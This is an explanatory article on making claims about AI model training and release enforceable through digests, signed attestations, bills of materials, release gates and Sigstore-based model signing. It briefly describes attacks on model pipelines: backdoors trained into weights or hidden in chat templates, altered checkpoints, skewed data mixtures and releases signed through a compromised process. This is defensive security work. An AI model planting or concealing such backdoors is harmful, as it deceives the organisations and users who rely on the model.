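# Turning claims about how an AI model was trained and released into enforceable controls

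## What makes a training or release claim enforceable?

An AI model reaches its users as a set of files, the largest of which hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Smaller files hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Publishers make claims about which datasets went into the training, which code and machines produced the weights, and which security scans the files passed. A claim is a statement by a named party that an artifact has a property or was produced in a certain way. An artifact is any file or set of files on the route from developer to user, such as model weights, a dataset, a software package or a container image (an application bundled with everything it needs to run).

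Most claims about models are prose on a web page, and no mechanism responds if they are false. Only some claims can be enforced, meaning that a control blocks the model from use, or holds it until a person has reviewed it, when the claim proves false or nobody can produce evidence for it.

### From dataset to deployment

Few teams train a language model from scratch. A typical team takes a base model, which another company has trained on a very large body of text, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of the team's own. This produces either a new full set of weights or an adapter, a small file of changes to the base model. The team packages the files and uploads them to a model hub, a site for sharing models such as Hugging Face. Another organisation downloads them, perhaps converts them to a different format, and runs them on its own servers.

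Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, describe how automated pipelines pull in weights, adapters, datasets, packages and container images from outside parties. They are concerned that publishers rarely bind their claims cryptographically to the files they describe, so some teams enforce a claim that others ignore.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) compares producing a model to producing software, which has had this problem for longer. Training data corresponds roughly to a program's dependencies (the outside packages it builds on), training code to source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into a working program, and the finished model to the program itself. Attackers can interfere at each stage, and some already have. According to press reports that the paper cites, ByteDance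 fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which could have let a stranger into somebody else's account. Other attackers register names that resemble those of well-known organisations and wait for downloads.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the parties that make and rely on claims along this route into producers, consumers and distributors. The company behind the base model is a producer, and the fine-tuning team is its consumer. That team then becomes a producer for its own customers, and what it tells them about the base model's training data is only as reliable as what the first company told it. The hub is a distributor, which can check the claims that pass through it and add its own, such as a scan result. CoSAI advises producers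 to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication, and a claim made only at publication would then cover the altered files.

Tan and colleagues list six training claims, which describe how an artifact came about and what influenced its behaviour, and six release claims, which limit how others can safely load and run it.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

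A digest is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's exact bytes. With SHA-256, a common method, the digest is 64 characters long whether the file holds a page of text or 200 gigabytes of weights, and changing one byte produces a different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can be used to identify the file.

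A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate or a published list of keys connects the public key to a name.

A developer can sign a model's digest directly, but such a signature conveys very little. SLSA's *Software attestations* (SLSA, for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for securing the way software gets made) puts it at a single bit of information, whose meaning the two sides must settle beforehand. It could mean "we made this" or "this is fit for production". An attestation solves the problem by putting the meaning into the signed text itself: it is a signed, machine-readable claim that names its artifact by digest.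 Here is an invented one, shortened for reading:

```
subject:         legal-summary.safetensors
                 sha256 = 9f2c...41ab
predicate type:  training data, version 1
predicate:       dataset = court-opinions-2025
                 sha256 = 07be...d35c
signed by:       release team, Example Labs
```

The subject identifies the artifact, the predicate holds the claim about it, and the predicate type specifies how a program should read the predicate. This layout follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, an open format that much of the software industry uses for such statements. Under the specification, a verifier matches the subject purely by digest, and the file name is optional. Renaming the file therefore does not affect the attestation, but fine-tuning the model or converting it to another format changes the digest, so the attestation does not cover the new version. An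 attacker cannot reuse a reputable model's attestation for a malicious one because the digests would differ, and editing the predicate would invalidate the signature.

### The claimant model

CoSAI recommends that model publishers state everything they want others to rely on as claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". It calls this the claimant model. The consumer first decides whether to trust A on this matter, then checks the signature and, if it is valid, accepts the claim. If A later turns out to have made a false claim, the consumer trusts A less or not at all.

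| Kind | What identity A attests | What a consumer can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | Recompute the digest and compare |
| Provenance | Process P, with inputs I, produced model X | Compare the listed inputs with a list of acceptable ones; whether the list is honest stays open |
| Generic property | Model X has property P, for example a certain score on a benchmark | Repeat the measurement, given the test data and the computing power |

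The first two kinds are familiar from ordinary software. CoSAI adds the third because consumers also want to know how a model behaves, and they can learn little about that from a list of what went into it.

Engineers at Google developed this idea for public logs of signed statements before it was applied to AI models. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's Trillian log software, gives the fuller version with four roles. A claimant makes a claim. A believer relies on it to do something that would be unreasonable if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts on the verifier's findings.

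Enforcing a claim can involve three different parties: one that relies on the claim, one that can check it and one that can punish a false one. Website security is the standard example. A certificate authority signs a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain domain. The browser relies on this statement to open the connection, but only the domain's owner can tell whether they asked for the certificate. When an authority misbehaves, the browser's vendor removes it from the list of authorities that the browser accepts.

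CoSAI's version is less complete here because it makes nobody responsible for finding false claims. It lets consumers withdraw trust after a false claim, and it mentions that hubs may validate claims independently and that auditors may trace a model's history. The lack of an assigned checker hardly matters for integrity claims, since every consumer can recompute a digest, but it matters a great deal for claims about training data, because most people with access to the data work for the claimant.

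### An authentic claim and a true one

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a text and that the text is unaltered, but not that the text is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for digital credentials such as diplomas and licences, states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The same limit applies to the invented attestation above. A consumer can check its model and dataset digests against the corresponding files, but no computation on the two digests reveals whether training on this dataset produced these weights. The consumer has to trust Example Labs on that point, because it could have trained on different data and signed the same text.

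People also tend to read more into a signature than the signer wrote. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* describes an imaginary phone maker that signs a small record for each software update, containing only a digest and a version number. The phone's updater relies on three claims when it installs the update: that the digest belongs to a genuine release, that no other release has the same version number, and that the update works and has no known security holes. The maker's security team can verify the first, and anyone with access to the log can verify the second. Verifying the third requires an outside company that analyses the update for malware, and the signed record doesn't include that claim. Trillian requires that a reader can derive the claim from the signed statement alone, so the third does not really qualify.

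In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of the open-source project TanStack, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) recounts that the attackers had got inside the project's own release process, so the malicious files carried cryptographically valid attestations naming the correct source repository, workflow and build service. A consumer who checked only that the package came from the expected builder would have accepted it. The attestations were accurate, but they didn't cover whether the developers had meant to release that code, which is what consumers wanted to know. A signature also shows only that it was made with the credential, which someone other than its owner may have controlled at the time.

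According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a signed build record may establish how a build ran, and a machine-readable inventory may establish which components an observer found, but neither should automatically count as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

Signatures are still useful. They let a consumer detect if a hub or anyone else has swapped the files, provided the consumer verifies the signature and knows which signer to expect, since an impostor can validly sign under a similar name. They also make it hard for a publisher to disown a statement later. CoSAI goes too far in writing that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability, because a signature on a false statement is, if anything, good evidence against the signer.

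### Four tests

Trillian asks three things of a claim: the claimant must sign it, a reader must be able to understand it from the statement alone, and it must be possible to show that it is false. These are requirements for a claim that somebody can check. For a claim that somebody can enforce, the list needs to include a consequence as well:

1. The claim applies to exact bytes, either because it names a digest or because the check runs on the file itself.
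2. Somebody can write it as a condition, which is a test on evidence that returns pass, fail or missing. "Missing" needs its own result because a model without a scan report has not failed a scan.
3. Somebody other than the claimant can check it, or has a reason to trust the signer.
4. A control acts when the condition fails. A control is the mechanism that does something about the result, such as a program that refuses to load a file, or a release gate, the checkpoint that admits, holds or rejects an artifact before it enters a trusted environment.

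The third test allows trust if there is a good reason for it. SLSA gives an example from software. A security engineer examines a build service once, in depth, and records its public key as trustworthy. A program can then verify the service's signature on every artifact, so nobody has to judge each developer who uses the service. This reason for trust has limits. For example, SLSA explicitly does not cover organisations that produce malicious software on purpose.

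On the fourth test, Google TrustFabric points out that without an arbiter, a phone would still install an update even if someone found a malicious entry in the log. How soon a control must act depends on the possible harm. Trillian distinguishes "trust but verify", where the believer acts at once and somebody checks later, from "verify before use", and suggests verifying first as the possible loss grows. For models, the choice often depends on the kind of claim. If a file runs hostile code as soon as a program opens it, checking afterwards is too late. If a training set turns out to contain unlicensed text, a company can still withdraw the model, although it may already have a legal problem.

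Many model cards, the descriptive pages that publishers post alongside their models, contain a sentence like "We trained this model on carefully filtered, publicly available data." Meiklejohn and colleagues note that readers have to take such information at face value, since nothing prevents the publisher from lying. At most, a reader may have some reason to trust the publisher. The sentence also names no digest, so the publisher can replace the weights and leave the text unchanged. "Carefully filtered" specifies no threshold or method, so nobody can turn it into a condition that a control could enforce. Signing the card would tie the sentence to the exact bytes of the model only if the card included the model's digest, and even then "carefully filtered" would still be vague.

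A rule about file formats is at the other end. Pickle, a common way of saving Python objects, can execute code while a program loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format for weights, stores the numbers and a description of their layout. An organisation can therefore accept weights in safetensors and refuse pickle, and Tan and colleagues include such a rule among their release claims. The check runs on the same bytes the organisation is about to load. It has a clear result, anybody can repeat it, and the loader can refuse the file. The rule does not need a signed claim, since CoSAI cites a ban on pickle as something a consumer's own policy can contain whether or not the publisher attests to the format. However, the rule only removes one way of running hostile code at loading time. It does not detect a backdoor in the weights themselves, meaning harmful behaviour that an attacker has trained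 into the model and that only appears on a rare trigger.

The format rule passes easily because the consumer holds all the evidence, so the publisher's claim adds almost nothing. Claims about training are harder to enforce because the publisher keeps the evidence. The attestation from Example Labs passes the first two tests because it names exact bytes, and a gate can compare the dataset's digest with a list of approved datasets and reject the model if the digest is not on the list. The third test depends entirely on whether the consumer has a reason to believe Example Labs.

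## Which condition and which control fit each claim?

The ban on pickle and the training-data attestation from Example Labs illustrate two of the twelve claims that Tan and colleagues list. A consumer who wants to enforce all twelve needs a separate condition for each, and often has to trust a different party each time.

### The twelve claims

The training claims are:

- Data lineage: the datasets, their versions or digests, and the sampling policy, meaning how the run drew examples from each dataset.
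- Code lineage: the training scripts, their configuration and the commit, which is the exact saved version in the code repository.
- Dependencies and environment: the lockfile (a list that fixes the version of every package), the digest of the container image and the versions of critical libraries.
- Hyperparameters: settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate schedule, the batch size and the random seeds.
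- Compute context: the type of accelerator chip and the versions of its driver and tools.
- Run metadata: start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the digests of the output files.

The release claims are:

- Artifact identity: name, version and digest, and optionally the signer.
- Format: which file formats the release uses and which unsafe ones it excludes.
- Embedded code: whether the release contains custom code, converters or loaders.
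- Static scan results: what scanners reported after examining the files without running them, and which versions of the scanners did so.
- Evaluation summary: the results of basic tests of the model, with their hashes (a hash here is the same thing as a digest).
- Deployment requirements: the access to network, file system and GPU that the model needs.

Tan and colleagues want publishers to sign the training claims as in-toto attestations with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Publishers would put the release claims in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, datasets, licences and references. They would bundle the AIBOM with the scan reports and signatures that support it.

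The four-page position paper only outlines its mapping from claims to controls. A diagram leads from claims through evidence to a decision, and a table lists suitable tools for each stage of the pipeline. The text doesn't state for each claim what a gate should test and what a pass would leave unverified.

Tan and colleagues had also planned but not run their evaluation. They intend to replay a known attack on the PyTorch library's packages, feed the gate malicious files that other researchers collected from Hugging Face, and test it on models with implanted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that flagged everything would score very well on this measure, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files is just as important. They announced a full paper with results, but it does not seem to have appeared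 by early October 2026.

### The mapping

The table below therefore extends the outline. Its conditions, its column of unproven remainders and its grades are its own and come from no published standard. The grades describe how somebody checks the claim:

- Recomputed: the consumer repeats the check on the files and doesn't need the publisher's word for the result.
- Attested: the consumer verifies a signature and then has to believe the signer.
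- Proved: hardware or cryptography limits what the publisher could falsely claim. The hardware is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a workload and signs a statement of the software it loaded.
- Sampled: somebody tests the model on some inputs, and the result is weak evidence about all the others.
- Not checkable: nobody has a method that returns pass or fail.

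| Claim | Condition | Evidence | Whom to trust | Control | What stays unproven | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Every dataset digest in the attestation is on the approved list | Signed list of datasets | Training team | Gate rejects unapproved data and holds the model if there is no list | Whether the run used other data too; whether the data are lawful and free of planted examples | Attested; proved in some research on fine-tuning |
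| Code lineage | The commit belongs to an approved repository and branch | Signed build record that names the commit | Build service, repository host | Gate rejects other commits | Whether the code is harmless | Attested |
| Dependencies and environment | Package versions and image digest match an approved set without known serious vulnerabilities | Lockfile, image digest, vulnerability database | Build service, database maintainers | Build stops, or gate rejects the model | Unlisted packages, unknown vulnerabilities | Attested |
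| Hyperparameters | The settings, once disclosed, match the signed hash | The hash, later the settings themselves | Training team | None at the gate; an auditor compares them in a dispute | Whether the run really used these settings | Attested; not checkable against a rule while hidden |
| Compute context | Chip type and driver version are on the approved list | Statement signed by the hardware or by the team | Chip maker, or training team | Gate rejects other platforms | What the machine computed | Proved if the hardware signs, otherwise attested |
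| Run metadata | The output digest equals the digest of the delivered model | Signed run record | Operator of the training platform | Gate rejects a mismatch | Whether the logs and times are complete and honest | Attested, apart from the comparison of digests |
| Artifact identity | The file's digest equals the signed one, and the signer is the expected one | File, signature | Whoever connects the key to a name | Loader refuses the file | Whether the model is safe or any good | Recomputed |
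| Format | All weights are in safetensors, and the package contains no pickle | The files | Maker of the program that reads them | Loader refuses the file | Backdoors in the weights | Recomputed |
| Embedded code | The package contains no code beyond what the publisher declared | The files, the declaration | Maker of the tool that looks for code | Gate blocks the model, or loader ignores custom code | Whether the declared code is harmless | Recomputed |
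| Static scan results | An accepted scanner version reported no serious finding for this digest | Scan report | Scanner's maker; also the report's signer, unless the consumer scans again | Gate blocks on a finding and holds the model if there is no report | Threats that the scanner cannot recognise | Recomputed after a new scan, otherwise attested |
| Evaluation summary | The score on a named test reaches a threshold | Results, digest of the test set | Evaluator, unless the consumer repeats the test | Gate holds the model for review | Behaviour on other inputs, including rare triggers | Sampled |
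| Deployment requirements | The requested permissions stay within those the policy allows | List of permissions | Maker of the sandbox | Sandbox denies everything else | Harm that is possible within the permissions | Recomputed |

No row gets the grade "not checkable", because each condition covers only the part of the claim that somebody can test. Most entries under "What stays unproven" would get that grade.

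Deployment requirements are a special case because the control can make the claim true. If a publisher states that its model needs no network access, the consumer can run the model in a container with the network switched off, without checking the claim first. If the claim is wrong, some feature breaks, but the model sends nothing out. A consumer who can rewrite a claim as a restriction on their own systems should usually do so, because the restriction works even if the publisher is dishonest.

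Run metadata connects the training claims to the release claims. The run record contains the digest of the files that training produced, and the release contains the digest of the released files. If the two differ, the signed training history describes a different model from the one the consumer received. The rest of the run record is often weak evidence. *Atlas* (2025), which proposes a framework for verifiable model histories, notes that common tools for logging training runs, such as Weights and Biases, typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. A team can sign an export from such a tool, but the signature doesn't rule out edits made to the log before the export.

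An accurate record of a training run's inputs and outputs can still miss what happened during the run. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes an insider who alters a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and then forces the run to restart from it. The attestation would still list the right datasets, code and final digest. To catch this, the training platform has to sign each checkpoint and verify the signature before it resumes. A condition on the run record can require evidence that it did.

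For data lineage, cryptography may eventually replace some of the trust in the training team. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing everything that went into it. The system's proof shows that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, using a declared training program and a dataset the publisher had committed to. A customer of Example Labs has to take the company's word for the link between dataset and weights, and this kind of proof would let the customer verify it. The proof would not show whether the publisher had the right to use the dataset.

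### Splitting a sentence into conditions

Suppose Example Labs writes on its model card: "Trained only on licensed data, built in our secure pipeline, and passed security scanning." A customer could turn this sentence into five conditions:

1. A valid attestation from Example Labs' training team names the model's digest and lists the training datasets with their digests.
2. Every dataset on the list has a licence record, and the customer's policy accepts that licence for training.
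3. A valid attestation from the build service names the model's digest, an approved code repository and an approved container image.
4. A scan report names the model's digest and comes from a scanner and version that the policy accepts.
5. The report contains no finding above the severity that the policy tolerates.

Each of these conditions returns pass, fail or missing, so a gate can act on the result. For example, the gate could reject a model if a dataset has an unacceptable licence, and hold it if there is no scan report. But a model could meet all five conditions even if the original sentence were false, because "only", "licensed" and "secure" mean more than the conditions test.

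"Only" excludes all other data, but Condition 1 still passes if the team also trained on another dataset and left it off the list. If Example Labs fine-tuned another company's base model, "only" also covers all the data used to train the base model, which Example Labs probably never saw.

"Licensed" is a legal conclusion. Condition 2 tests whether a record exists and whether the licence named in it is on a list. It doesn't test whether the party that granted the licence owned the text, or whether the terms permit this kind of training. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends complete data provenance with verified sources as the remedy for training on unauthorised data. Provenance helps because a lawyer can't assess the rights to a text without knowing where it came from, but somebody still has to assess them.

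The customer could break "secure" down further by requiring that two people reviewed every change to the training code, that only a few people could write to the storage for weights, and that the platform verified each checkpoint. All of these can become conditions if Example Labs is willing to produce the evidence. "Secure" would still include a judgement that these measures are enough, which could be wrong, since the TanStack attack got through a release process whose attestations were all valid.

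"Security scanning" has a different problem, which is that it doesn't specify what the scan looked for. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* gives a useful rule for such cases. Every claim c requires a set of properties, Req(c). Every piece of evidence e reports some properties, but counts only for those that its source is competent to establish, which the paper calls the source's capability profile:

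```
Trusted(e) = Properties(e) ∩ Capability(source of e)

c has sufficient evidence if
    Req(c) ⊆ union of Trusted(e) over all passing e that support c
    and no evidence on c reports a fail or an error
```

Suppose the customer takes "passed security scanning" to require three properties: no known malware, no unsafe code that runs on loading, and no packages with known vulnerabilities. A scanner built to find unsafe loading code can establish only the second, so a clean report from it isn't sufficient evidence for the claim, however good the scanner is. If the customer then adds a malware scanner and a package scanner and one of them reports a problem, the claim fails even though the other two scanners' reports are clean. In the paper's strict version, a system rejects any evidence that goes beyond what its source's profile allows. For instance, a unit test cannot establish that a person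 with authority approved a release.

Example Labs could instead write: "Our training team attests that this run read the three datasets listed here, with these licence records. Our build service ran commit 4d1e in this container image. These three scanners reported no findings on 1 October." This is less impressive as advertising, but the customer can see who signed each part and what to compare it with.

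### Presence, absence and completeness

The claim that a run used only a certain dataset is among those that are hard to check, because the publisher needs a record of everything the run read and some assurance that the record has no gaps. To support the weaker claim that the run used the dataset, the publisher needs just one record from a signer whom the consumer trusts.

A consumer can easily check a claim of absence if they hold everything that needs searching. For example, a program can check "This package contains no pickle files" by going through the files. But checking "This model contains no backdoor" would mean searching every input that anyone might ever give the model. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis alone cannot fully detect such threats.

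A publisher can sometimes replace a claim of absence with a claim of presence. Instead of the publisher promising that a run used no other data, the operator of the training platform could attest that the job had no network access and could read only storage whose contents match the listed digests. The absence of other data then follows from how the platform confined the job, and the consumer has to trust the platform's operator instead of the training team. The attestation still doesn't cover the base model's earlier training or any data packed into the container image.

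Software inventories can also be incomplete. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, matched the software in 17 data-science workflows against public vulnerability databases. Their system found 91.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities it should have found, and missed the rest mainly because of undocumented dependencies and ambiguous version numbers. A claim of "no known vulnerabilities" therefore depends on the quality of the inventory as well as on the software. The paper suggests flagging components that nobody can verify and marking the AIBOM as partially attested. A gate should treat that mark as missing evidence, not as a pass.

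The same paper also shows that an AIBOM can be valid yet establish little about the training data. Its sample file identifies the model by a SHA-256 digest, but the training data only by a name, a version and an identification number. Somebody could change the data without changing the record, although elsewhere the paper does recommend digests for datasets. The paper's validation script requires a list of properties for each component but doesn't require the list to mention training data, so a file with an empty list passes. A gate that accepts every valid file would therefore check the file's layout but not the data lineage.

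Hashing a claim also limits how a condition can use it. Tan and colleagues list hyperparameters and compute context followed by "hashed", but don't make clear whether the hash covers each whole entry or only its last item, such as the random seeds. If it covers everything, the publisher commits to its settings without revealing them. It can disclose them later in a dispute, and an auditor can check that they match the hash. Until the publisher does so, no gate can test a rule such as "learning rate below 0.001", because the hash of a number doesn't reveal its size.

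When only a few values are acceptable, a gate can get around this by hashing every approved combination of chip and driver and looking for a match, provided that both sides write the combination in exactly the same way. However, outsiders can use the same method to guess settings that the publisher wanted to keep secret. A careful publisher would therefore add a random value before hashing, which would also stop the gate from finding a match this way.

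### Risk catalogues and legal matrices

Most mappings by other organisations start from something other than claims. The Coalition for Secure AI starts from threats and gives a mitigation and an impact for each. Some of its mitigations are almost conditions. It recommends strict policies that prevent the deployment of models without proper documentation to counter missing or false provenance, and accepting only safe formats to counter files that run code when loaded. Other mitigations, such as "regular dependency updates", describe good practice without a result that a machine could test.

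The catalogue still helps to find gaps in the twelve claims. One gap concerns mixture weights, which set how much of the training data comes from each source, for example 80 per cent from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. An attacker who changes these weights can bias the model without altering any dataset. Tan and colleagues' data lineage claim could cover the weights under "sampling policies", but a condition that compares only the datasets' digests would not detect the change.

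Code review is another gap. The catalogue recommends that two people review changes to the code that defines a model, because an insider could use that code to plant a backdoor. The code lineage claim records which commit the run used, but not whether anybody reviewed it. A consumer could add a condition that somebody other than the author approved the commit, which would mean trusting the repository host. The catalogue also lists dangers that arise only once a model is in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads, and no condition on training or release can catch those.

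A talk in the Open Source Security Foundation's October 2026 conference programme (OpenSSF, 2026) is more practical and matches four gaps in AI pipelines with existing tools. For fragmented data lineage, it uses Marquez, a lineage tracker. For training environments that nobody can verify, it uses remote attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about its own state. It uses SLSA and Sigstore for unsigned models, and turns logged events into signed tokens for pipeline histories that someone could edit unnoticed. These tools mostly strengthen claims graded "attested" in the table, and move claims about the training environment closer to "proved". They don't address what the data contain or how the model behaves.

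AIBOM standards start from an inventory. The schema in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) has ten categories, including a general overview of the model that covers its purpose, a contact address, installation instructions and a workflow diagram. People who work with the model need this information, but a gate can do little more with a contact address than check that the field isn't empty.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX, an international standard for software inventories, to cover AI. The group considered 103 candidate fields and chose to put adoption ahead of completeness. The resulting profile for models has 20 fields, five of them mandatory, and the one for datasets has 18, six of them mandatory. This was probably sensible, since few publishers would fill in a hundred fields. But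 a consumer can't expect every valid SPDX file to contain evidence for all twelve claims, so it has to state in its own policy which optional fields it requires.

The working group also compared its fields with the EU AI Act and with guidance on medical devices. Such a comparison can show that the format has a place for the information a law requires, but not whether that information is present and correct.

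Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) go further in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* and assign a check to each duty. They tested their system in a controlled environment of the kind researchers use to analyse sensitive data such as health records. The table shows four of the duties in their matrix, which come from the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and publications by the US standards agency NIST. The last column, which assesses the checks, is not part of the matrix.

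| Duty | Fields in the AIBOM | What the check confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 5(1)(f): integrity and confidentiality | Combined hash of the inventory, scripts, configuration and outputs; storage path; time | Nobody changed the approved files between review and release | Whether anybody read the data without permission |
| GDPR Articles 30 and 35: records of processing and impact assessment | Session identifier, policy version, data handling flags, reviewer's pseudonym | Every output has a documented context and reviewer | Whether the documents describe the processing correctly |
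| NIST SP 800-53: flaw remediation and vulnerability scanning | Vulnerability identifiers, scan time, scanner and version | A scan took place with a recorded tool | Whether anybody fixed the flaws |
| NIST SP 800-161: supply-chain risk | Supplier, licence, origin, risk notes | The record contains this information | Whether it is accurate and the risk acceptable |

In each of these rows, the check covers less than the duty requires. The GDPR's rule on integrity and confidentiality is the clearest case, because a hash can reveal that somebody changed a file but not that somebody copied it. Passing the check is therefore evidence of integrity but not of confidentiality, so it doesn't establish compliance with the article.

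The matrix also records each result only as pass or fail, so a reviewer may need to open the attached diagnostic notes to tell a violated duty from an empty field. The system stops the release of outputs when its own monitoring fails, but it does not yet block a workflow when it finds a vulnerability. It shows the finding to a human reviewer instead. The paper leaves automatic blocking to future work, partly because regulators would first have to accept the thresholds.

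## How are claims tied to a model's files, and how many models carry them?

The invented attestation from Example Labs named a single file of weights. A real release usually consists of weights split across several files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and often a chat template, which sets out how the software arranges a conversation before the model processes it. An attacker can target any of these files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) mentions backdoors that sit entirely in the chat template, which a signature on the weights alone would not reveal.

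The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) is an open format for signing all the files of a model together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced it in June 2025, after working with Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and the free program model-signing implements it.

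### Signing the manifest

The program first computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into portions and hash these separately, so that several processors share the work. It then writes each file's path and digest into a manifest, which is a list of everything that belongs to the model. Here is an invented one for Example Labs, again shortened:

```
predicate type:  model signature, version 1
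subjects:
  weights-1-of-2.safetensors   sha256 = 9f2c...41ab
  weights-2-of-2.safetensors   sha256 = 3d80...c7e2
  config.json                  sha256 = b51f...09d4
  tokenizer.json               sha256 = 62aa...e813
```

This is the same in-toto layout as before, but with several subjects. The predicate is almost empty because, in a basic signature, the signer claims only that these files belong together and come from that signer. The format allows further claims, such as the sources of the training data or the hardware, but support for these custom fields was still to come when OpenSSF announced OMS. CoSAI suggests also computing one root digest over the whole list, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single string.

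The publisher then signs the manifest. The program saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to verify the signature in one small file, separate from the model. The model files don't change, so the method works with any weight format and publishers don't have to repackage anything.

OMS lets the publisher choose the key. The traditional option is a long-lived private key, either on its own or with a certificate from a certificate authority, which may be the publisher's own. The publisher has to store this key safely for years. If somebody steals it, they can sign malicious models in the publisher's name until consumers learn to reject the key.

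### Short-lived certificates and public logs

Sigstore avoids this problem by creating a new key pair for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default for model signing. It works as follows:

1. The developer, or the automated training job, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. The program creates a temporary key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that connects the temporary public key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
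3. The program signs the manifest with the temporary private key, which nobody needs again.
4. The program records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them.
5. Rekor returns a timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry. The program stores both in the signature file.

Consumers can verify the model years later, after the certificate has expired, because the timestamp in the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

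The proof in the last step relies on a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats until one digest remains. To show that an entry is in the log, the log supplies the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the top. The consumer recomputes the path and compares the result with the log's published top digest. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 digests.

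Logs of this kind detect misuse but do not prevent it, as Meiklejohn and colleagues explain. Sigstore therefore overstates what a log can do when it writes that monitoring the log means a rogue insider cannot release new models as if the company had signed them. An insider who can log in as the release team can still sign a model, and consumers may accept it. The company can find the entry afterwards, but only if somebody compares the log with the list of releases the company planned. Looking for unfamiliar identities isn't enough. The TanStack attackers, for example, signed through the project's genuine release process.

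The log also helps prevent a hub from giving one customer a special version of a model and everybody else the normal one. If consumers require a log entry, any signed version has to appear in public, where the publisher can notice it. Companies that don't want to announce their internal models this way can run a private Sigstore instance or use their own certificates, but then outsiders can't monitor what they sign.

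### Checking at download and before loading

To verify a model, the consumer's program needs the model's files, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. It checks that the certificate names this identity, that the signature on the manifest is valid and, for Sigstore signatures, that the log entry exists. It then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares each with the manifest. If any file differs or is missing, verification fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models. After the small configuration file is deleted, the program reports a mismatch even though the weights are intact.

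The consumer has to know which signer identity to expect. If they copy it from the model's page on the hub, an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can replace the model, the signature and the identity together. An organisation should therefore keep its own list of accepted signers and have a person review changes to it.

CoSAI advises consumers to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check is necessary because a model may sit for months in internal storage, where many employees and automated jobs can change it. Google (2025) recommends verification before every use, including when a publisher uploads the model to a hub and when a company selects it for deployment. Hubs can also reject uploads that have an invalid signature or contain files the manifest doesn't list. A consumer who relies on the hub's check must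 trust the hub not to swap the files, and signatures are meant partly to remove the need for that trust.

### Why one manifest is better than many signatures

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, as some Linux distributions do with their software packages, but the signatures wouldn't show which files belong together. Someone could combine the current version's weights with the tokenizer or chat template from an older version that had a known flaw, and every check would still pass. The manifest prevents this because it lists one specific combination of files.

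The other traditional method is to pack everything into a single file and sign that. This keeps the parts together, but changing one line of the configuration means hashing and distributing the whole package again. Red Hat notes that an operating system image is rarely larger than about 6 gigabytes, while Hugging Face recommended splitting weights into pieces of around 20 gigabytes each. With a manifest, the publisher needs to hash only the changed file before signing the new list.

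Consumers also benefit, because some hubs offer the same model in several formats. A consumer who only uses the safetensors version can check those files against the manifest and ignore the others. This doesn't weaken the check as long as they verify every file they load.

### After fine-tuning or quantization

A model that has been fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise changed no longer matches its old signature, so CoSAI asks whoever changed it to sign the new version. For very large models, signing each new version repeats a lot of work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the digests on the graphics processors that already hold the model, and using Merkle trees so that only the changed parts need hashing again.

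When a team fine-tunes a model with an adapter, the base model's files stay the same, so their signature remains valid, and the team can sign the adapter separately. But neither signature covers the combination, which is what the consumer runs, so the team should sign a manifest that lists both the base model's files and the adapter.

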